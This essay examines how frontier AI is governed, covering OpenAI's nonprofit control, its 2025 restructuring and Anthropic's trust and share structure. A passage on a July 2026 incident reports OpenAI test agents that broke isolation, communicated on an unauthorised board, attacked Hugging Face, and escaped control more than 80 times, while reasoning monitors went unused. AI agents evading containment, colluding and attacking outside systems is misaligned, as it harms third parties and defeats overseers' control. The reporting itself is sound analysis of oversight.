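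The supply of new chips is in even fewer hands. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining was when the consultants proposed that an international body own the world's uranium mines. Prospectors soon found far more uranium than the consultants had expected. Control over chips could weaken too, because rivals can build their own factories, though this takes longer than opening a mine.

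Even a perfect custodian of chips would lose some control over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers, including several from Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, far faster than any decline in the plutonium needed for a bomb. At that rate, performance that costs $100 million in computing today would cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four. A university department would eventually be able to afford what only a few giant companies could at first.

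Controlling chips remains useful after a model's weights have been stolen, because a thief needs many chips to run a large model at scale. A custodian who controlled the chips could stop the thief from running a million copies at once, but someone who wants help designing a virus needs only one copy.

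## Whether trustees keep to their purpose when it costs money

Entrusting a technology to a few people does little good if they stop serving the purpose they accepted. In mission drift, a commercial or institutional aim gradually replaces a custodian's stated purpose. OpenAI is the fullest modern test of whether trustees can resist this. A nonprofit with a duty to benefit all of humanity has controlled OpenAI since 2015, and its technology is now so valuable that one cautious decision can cost billions of dollars.

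### From a charity to a capped-profit company

OpenAI was incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015, according to its court filing (OpenAI, 2025). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

OpenAI's founders hoped for $1 billion in donations, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million, far too little to train frontier models. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of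 a donation". Microsoft, the largest investor, got rights to OpenAI's technology but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the nonprofit would govern.

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described such changes as a way to pursue its mission while competing with companies focused on private gain. The argument is serious because a charity that can't afford computers will have no powerful technology to look after. But it could justify almost any change, since some competitor will nearly always have more money. The company OpenAI created in 2019 also gave investors and employees a large financial stake in decisions that the nonprofit was supposed to make without regard to profit.

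### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this without the investors' consent.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four had left the board.

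The evidence is mixed on whether this was a victory of money over mission, as people often describe it. The directors did not point to a dangerous model they wanted to stop. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. But Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Some employees may also have supported Altman because they thought the directors had behaved badly.

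Whatever their reasons for dismissing the chief executive, OpenAI's directors could not make his staff stay. The Insulin Committee could refuse one manufacturer because it could license another, but OpenAI's directors had only one company. Without its researchers, they would have controlled little besides some model weights, and would still have had a large computing bill to pay.

### The 2025 restructuring

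Investors increasingly wanted OpenAI to be an ordinary company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't convert within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would keep some shares and support work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

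OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners who had opposed the conversion, compared the result with the earlier versions.

| | 2019 company | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
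|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control | It manages the company through its board | None beyond a minority shareholder's | It appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | No priority for the mission | The mission alone counts in safety and security decisions |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the limits | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, with a right to more shares later |
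| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over directors and safety |

In 2015 the mission governed everything OpenAI did. By the end of 2025 the mission had clear priority only in decisions about safety and security. This is mission drift by the nonprofit's own standards, although the drift would have gone much further if the two attorneys general had not intervened.

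The nonprofit also has more to lose from caution than before. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its original stake implied a valuation of $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. The shares it already owns give it one too. They were worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1 percent would have cost the nonprofit about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend on its charitable work in a year.

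### What OpenAI promised

The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones:

- **Directors.** Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
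- **Halting releases.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- **Separation.** The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director must also serve only the nonprofit.
- **Information.** The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

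The nonprofit's power over directors is limited because shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted a 26 percent stake against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. That would be difficult to achieve, but directors who regularly put the mission ahead of profit might eventually unite the other shareholders against them. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up.

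Almost all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. They supervise decisions they helped make, and a director who sides with the company in one meeting is unlikely to overrule it in the next. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned Danish companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from management. OpenAI must give these directors annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but does not remove it.

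The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. Suppose fixing a dangerous flaw in a new model would take two months and cost $500 million in lost sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger. OpenAI's directors can't count shareholders' losses at all. They could still argue that the mission requires a quick release, because people would benefit from the model sooner or because the company needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The rule can't easily prevent directors from equating OpenAI's interests with humanity's in this way.

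The rule also covers only "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's interests and the public's may differ just as sharply. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, so outsiders can't tell exactly what those rights cover.

### The committee's first year

The Safety and Security Committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted.

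Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in an audit of OpenAI's promises, and finds it encouraging. The delays show that the committee does more than advise, unlike many safety teams inside AI companies. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. Those details matter because a delay that costs the company a week's sales is a much easier test than one that lets a rival take the lead.

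Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less reassuring answer at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone to research AI safety, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit doesn't run laboratories, but under the 2025 agreement it is supposed to check the company's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employs anyone to do this. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend heavily on the company for information.

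### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their computer security skills. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain's audit, which draws largely on OpenAI's published account, lists several occasions when OpenAI might have stopped the tests.

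| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages that month but didn't understand their significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the security tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired |
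| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face discovered it.

The committee's best-known power is its right to approve releases. That was useless here because OpenAI had not yet released the models, and a model can do damage during testing. The committee also has a duty to oversee safety during development, so it could have demanded stronger barriers around the tests or closer monitoring, but only if it knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about them, though it has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

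It is harder to say whether money was to blame. A company in a hurry to test its next model has an obvious reason to resume work three days after a crash, but so does an engineer who thinks he has fixed the problem. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems during testing, so OpenAI's structure can't be the whole explanation. But the nonprofit's control was supposed to make OpenAI more careful than competitors facing the same pressures, and in this case it didn't.

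OpenAI slowed some of its training in August and promised new safeguards. By 28 August it had restarted its largest training run, but it had not updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, since April 2025. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for models with "critical" abilities before any model reached that level, but it then rated its next model, Astra, "critical" for computer security while the policy still lacked those safeguards.

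A second policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is weaker. Under the older policy OpenAI commits to working with outside testers, while under the newer one it only "may" seek their views. California can penalise the company for breaking the newer policy. OpenAI has kept some of its most demanding promises out of the document that the state can most directly enforce, so on those promises it is closest to being a mere steward.

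### The audit and the missing report

The September 2026 audit comes from campaigners who considered the restructuring a major loss for the public. One signatory, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, was acting against OpenAI in a separate lawsuit two months later. Even so, the audit is fairly restrained. Of 20 promises, it rates OpenAI compliant on five and presumably compliant on eight more, usually because the relevant facts are private. It finds possible breaches of three promises: to put the mission first in safety decisions, to give the nonprofit enough resources and to have a majority of independent directors. It rates one promise partly kept and one uncertain, and leaves two unrated because their deadlines had not arrived.

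One of those two was the promise to appoint another director who served only the nonprofit. OpenAI kept it on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

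Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge and no duty to the company's shareholders. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026) dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, since only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit. That count is correct, but the committee can block a release without the agreement of the company's board, so two independent members on the committee may matter more than two on the full board.

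The other outstanding promise was the first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October. OpenAI had not published it when the audit appeared. According to the audit, the report should explain when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has and who told it about the July incident. A report without those facts would satisfy the agreement, but the public would learn little from it about whether the trustees are doing their job.

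The campaigners also point to directors' outside interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares, about two months after the 2025 agreement. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. These interests don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent, so the public has to trust the judgement of the people whose independence is in doubt.

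In November, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri answered criticism of the company's safety record. He said that since the July incident it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that disobey instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments should make problems harder to hide, but they don't answer the complaint about the nonprofit, because only the trustees have a duty to act on any danger the assessors report.

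### Why Musk's claim failed

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. He had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, and argued that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by running the organization for private gain.

In May 2026, after a trial, the court dismissed this claim because Musk had brought it too late. The time limit for suing usually runs from when a person knew or should have known about the wrong, and OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, more than five years before Musk sued. The court did not need to decide whether the claim would otherwise have succeeded, so its judgment leaves open whether OpenAI ever held its assets in trust for the purpose Musk described, and whether its leaders betrayed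 that purpose.

Musk was also poorly placed to speak for humanity. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a fake meant to disrupt its business. He had asked Bonta to join his case, but Bonta declined that April, replying that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public and seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes, as Reuters reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer answered that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

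### What an attorney general can do

A donor who makes an outright gift to an American charity usually can't sue over how the charity uses it, and an ordinary citizen has even less standing. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its money defending itself against rivals and people with baseless complaints. Enforcement is instead mainly the attorney general's job. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

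An attorney general doesn't have to show a personal loss and can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, much longer than a private claimant normally has. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, and must pay for experts to help him review the change. If the two sides disagree about the agreement, they can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

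An attorney general doesn't have to do what citizens ask. In *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, a group of organisations urged Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. He negotiated conditions and left the assets where they were. A coalition later asked him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, which the company reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Teri Olle, quoted by the Economic Security Project, said evidence from Musk's trial had exposed OpenAI's "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status". A public sale would make it much harder to change OpenAI's structure later, because thousands of new shareholders would have bought shares on the promise of that structure.

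### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the July incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

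Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If he is right, a year of scheduled meetings with OpenAI's leaders did not give him a reliable picture of what was going wrong.

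Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. His first point is partly true, as the incidents at Anthropic and Meta show, but neither company had an attack on the scale of July's.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would pay 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, too little to affect them much. A court could reach a much larger figure by counting each misled customer as a separate violation. Orders about how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than either penalty.

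Private groups can seek some of the same orders. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over similar incidents. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask only for a court order, because under that law only public officials can collect civil penalties. Unlike the state, private claimants must also show that they lost money or property.

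Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither claim requires him to prove that OpenAI's directors broke their duty to humanity, and he could have sued an ordinary AI company on much the same grounds. Charity law gave him the leverage to win the 2025 conditions, but no court has yet used that law to decide whether the directors kept to their purpose. When he signed the 2025 agreement, he reserved the right to bring such a case.

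## Who chooses, checks and removes the custodians

Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controls it. Anthropic has no controlling charity, and its founders instead set up a private trust that chooses its own members and most of the company's directors.

### How Anthropic's trust works

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it started from a gap in company law. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders first. A public benefit corporation allows its directors to consider everyone else, but everyone else still has no way to hold them to it. Anthropic's answer was to create a stockholder with votes and no money at stake. The arrangement has five steps:

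1. Five trustees run the trust. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Delaware law binds them to the trust's purpose, which matches the company's.
2. The trust holds a single share of a special kind, called Class T, which pays no dividends.
3. That share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.
4. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who runs the company.
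5. When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees elect a successor by majority vote.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the company's final prospectus. They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone. Morley and colleagues add that trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data.

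The trustees can't stop a dangerous model themselves. The company's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. They would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them. Even the directors' role is uncertain. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. (At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release directly.)

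The trust could choose only one director at first, and gained the right to choose a majority in February 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October, which left the trust with three of the six directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three that summer, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

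### Whether stockholders can still override the trust

The 2023 design let stockholders change the trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent if a supermajority, a set share of votes well above half, agreed. The required share rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic considered the trust an experiment and called this provision a "failsafe" in case the experiment went badly. It did not announce how large the supermajorities had to be. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an early version of the charter also required approval from 75 percent of the board to change the charter's terms on the trust.

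In June, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard law paper that compared the trust with OpenAI's foundation. The paper preferred Anthropic's structure, but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. By October the charter contained no such power. On loops's reading, the Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several groups of stockholders agreed. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

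It is unclear whether the override survived the share offering in November. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that investors can't easily do it alone. But the October filing also covers the possibility that the Class T share is gone or belongs to somebody with no commitment to the mission. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

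If the override does survive, the founders may have gained the most from it. They now hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. If an override needed 75 percent of those votes, investors could never reach that figure without the founders, who would need only about half of everyone else's votes. The override once protected investors from the trustees, but it would now mainly give the founders a way to get rid of the trustees.

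### The founders' share

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. It raised about $117 billion after costs, including a private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its stock into five classes:

- **Class A** is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- **Class N** earns the same profits but has almost no votes. Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the company's stock, and Google, with 13.4 percent, hold this class.
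- **Class F** is one share belonging to a company that the seven co-founders own. It has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.
- **Class T** is the trust's share.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders, who can vote only on a few matters.

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides shareholders' proposals. The founders hold a majority in this vote, so they can win without anybody else's support. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven founders owned about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they had roughly a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake. The Class F share lets them keep their voting majority after they do, and the company can't dilute that majority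 by issuing more stock.

The filing justifies this by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Robert Dahl objected to claims of this kind in his argument against guardians. The founders probably do understand the technology and the mission better than most investors. But if they are wrong, investors, customers and the public will have no vote to correct them.

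If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. They lose that share once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Anthropic would then get a staggered board, with directors divided into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms. Only two or three of the seven board seats would come up for election in any year, so a buyer of most of the stock would need at least two elections to win a majority of the board, even if the trust no longer existed.

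### The seventh seat

For only one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice of director, or their decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If it does, the company's employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker.

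The trust and the founders each control only three board seats outright, so in a serious dispute the remaining seat would decide who had a majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders, sits on the committee that can send the choice for that seat to the employees. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Nasdaq exempts companies that a single holder controls, and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one of them.

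Employees might be good judges because they know more than most outsiders about whether the company is behaving responsibly, and some joined because of its mission. But many own stock, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed the chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him. If Anthropic's trustees tried to replace a popular director to slow the company down, they might face the same opposition in a formal vote.

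### Complaints about the trust

Frazier calls choosing five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. A group that selects its own members can keep choosing people who think alike, and outsiders cannot vote against its choices or have a say in whether a trustee gets another year.

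By October 2026, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. He chaired the group, and the other members were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee. But a ban on owning stock does little to keep trustees independent if they can hope for a senior job at the company. A waiting period between the two roles would be an easy remedy.

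Critics also complain of secrecy. Four days before the October filing, a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque and said its rules were undisclosed. The filings have since disclosed how many trustees there are, how they are chosen, how long they serve and which directors they elect. The charter is also public. Loops had asked for two more documents, the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. A summary is a poor substitute for these two documents because they are the most likely to show who could overrule the trustees.

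The trust's purpose is also hard to measure. The trust has to ensure that Anthropic balances profit against developing AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting good. Trustees could cite that aim to justify either holding a model back because it might be dangerous or releasing it early because it might cure diseases. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is succeeding. By comparison, anyone with a laboratory could test whether the Insulin Committee's licensees were selling pure insulin.

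Anthropic (2026) has tried to be more specific in a Public Benefit Report, which it plans to publish every year and which ends with comments from the trustees. The report sets out five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. This is an improvement, but most of the goals depend heavily on governments and other companies, so Anthropic can reasonably say that it was not to blame if they are missed. It would be much easier to hold the company to a goal such as never releasing a model before outside testers have finished testing it.

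Finally, few people can take the trustees to court. Under the 2023 terms, only Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust. Going public made it easier to sue the company's directors. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public good if together they own $2 million of its stock, which was about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the first week's closing price. A campaign group could afford that. But such a suit would rarely succeed, because the law protects any decision that directors made with good information and no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. The trustees could also carry on as before, since the suit would be against the directors.

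### Protection from investors and buyers

Defenders of the structure can answer several of these complaints by asking who else should choose the trustees. Trustees chosen by investors would probably come to serve investors, which would defeat the purpose, and trustees chosen by a president might come under the political pressure that American broadcasters have faced. When trustees pick their own successors, the new trustees at least don't owe their jobs to someone who wants favours in return.

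The structure also protects the company from buyers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the company's estimated value that the directors' duty to stockholders would have required them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh things other than price. At Anthropic, somebody who bought every Class A and Class N share would still not control the board, because the trust and the founders elect all the directors.

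This helps if the main danger is that a reckless or hostile owner gets hold of a frontier model. It does less to limit pressure from customers and suppliers, which doesn't depend on votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and that $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Several of the companies it has to pay are also stockholders with almost no votes, but their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Nobody has shown that a supplier used these rights to influence a safety decision. Still, a company with bills this large will find it hard to stop selling its best model for long, whoever elects its directors.

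Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic made a decision of that kind ten days after the offering closed.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) The company would use the time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

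The decision was probably expensive, even though smaller research projects continued, because about $8 billion of Anthropic's commitments would fall due over the six weeks. Its effect on safety may be modest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

We don't know whether the trust had any part in the decision. The trustees may have pressed for it, approved of it when asked, or only heard about it. They have no formal power over training schedules, and the chief executive could have ordered the delay without them. The structure may still have helped him, because stockholders who disliked the delay could not vote him out. But that protection came largely from the founders' share, and it would have applied equally if he had decided to speed up.

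A better test of the trust would be its directors forcing a delay that the chief executive opposed, but no such case is publicly known. The chair of OpenAI's committee has at least testified to requesting delays.

### The rules compared

The table sets Anthropic's trust beside other custodians. The last column covers the powers to remove a custodian or enforce its duty.

| Custodian | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | Who can enforce its duty | Has anyone used these powers? |
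|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin Committee | The University of Toronto | The university | Unclear outside the university | No known case |
| Atomic Energy Commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, for misconduct or neglect; Congress, by abolishing it | The president and Congress | Yes. Truman upheld its custody of the bombs in 1948, presidents later ended it, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974 |
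| American broadcasters | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), by granting licences | The FCC, by refusing renewal | The FCC and, since 1966, viewers in court | Rarely. Viewers got a court to overturn a Mississippi station's renewal in 1969 |
| Berg's group of biologists, 1974 | The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg, who chose the others | Nobody | Nobody | No, but scientists appear to have kept to the pause |
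| Smallpox laboratories | Their own governments, with the World Health Organization's approval | In practice, their own governments | No court; the World Health Organization can inspect and refuse experiments | Partly. Inspections continue, but four deadlines for destroying the virus have passed |
| ICANN's directors | Member bodies and a nominating committee | The Empowered Community | The Empowered Community and California's attorney general | Yes. The attorney general helped stop the .org sale in 2020, but users' petitions failed in 2025 and 2026 |
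| OpenAI's nonprofit | Its own board | Its own board, or a court | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Yes. They negotiated conditions in 2025, and California sued in 2026 under other laws |
| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees; the company's board chose the first ones | The other trustees, at least by not renewing a term | The company and some long-standing stockholders | No known case |

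The people a custodian is supposed to benefit almost never choose it. ICANN comes closest because one of its member bodies is a committee for ordinary internet users, but that committee can't do much without allies. The other custodians got their positions from a government, an institution that already owned the technology, or their own predecessors.

Nearly every time an enforcer has changed what a custodian did, a public official or a court was involved. These enforcers could demand documents, give orders and pay their lawyers, and they could act without having lost any money themselves. They also had interests of their own, as presidents did in the dispute over the bombs and the FCC did in its dealings with broadcasters. Two independent enforcers are therefore safer than one. OpenAI had to satisfy attorneys general in two states, so a sympathetic official in one office would not have been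 enough.

The Mississippi television case is the only one in the table where beneficiaries themselves enforced a custodian's duty and won. The viewers could do this because a court had given them a right to be heard, which the Samoans who petitioned the League of Nations never had.

The power to remove a custodian can work without being used or leaving any trace, because a custodian may behave well knowing that somebody could remove it. But this depends on the enforcer wanting what the beneficiaries want. The biologists of 1974 had no enforcer and kept their promise anyway, probably because they lost little by waiting and their colleagues would have noticed anyone who cheated. Neither is true of a company racing to train a frontier model in secret.

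Anthropic's trust has the most awkward enforcers in the table. The company is unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient towards it. Stockholders have more reason to sue if the trustees are so cautious that the share price falls. The threat of a lawsuit therefore pushes the trustees mostly towards commercial success, although the founders created the trust to push the other way. Delaware's statute allows a trust agreement to specify who may enforce a purpose trust, so the drafters could have added an enforcer with the opposite interest, such as a public official or an independent safety organisation.
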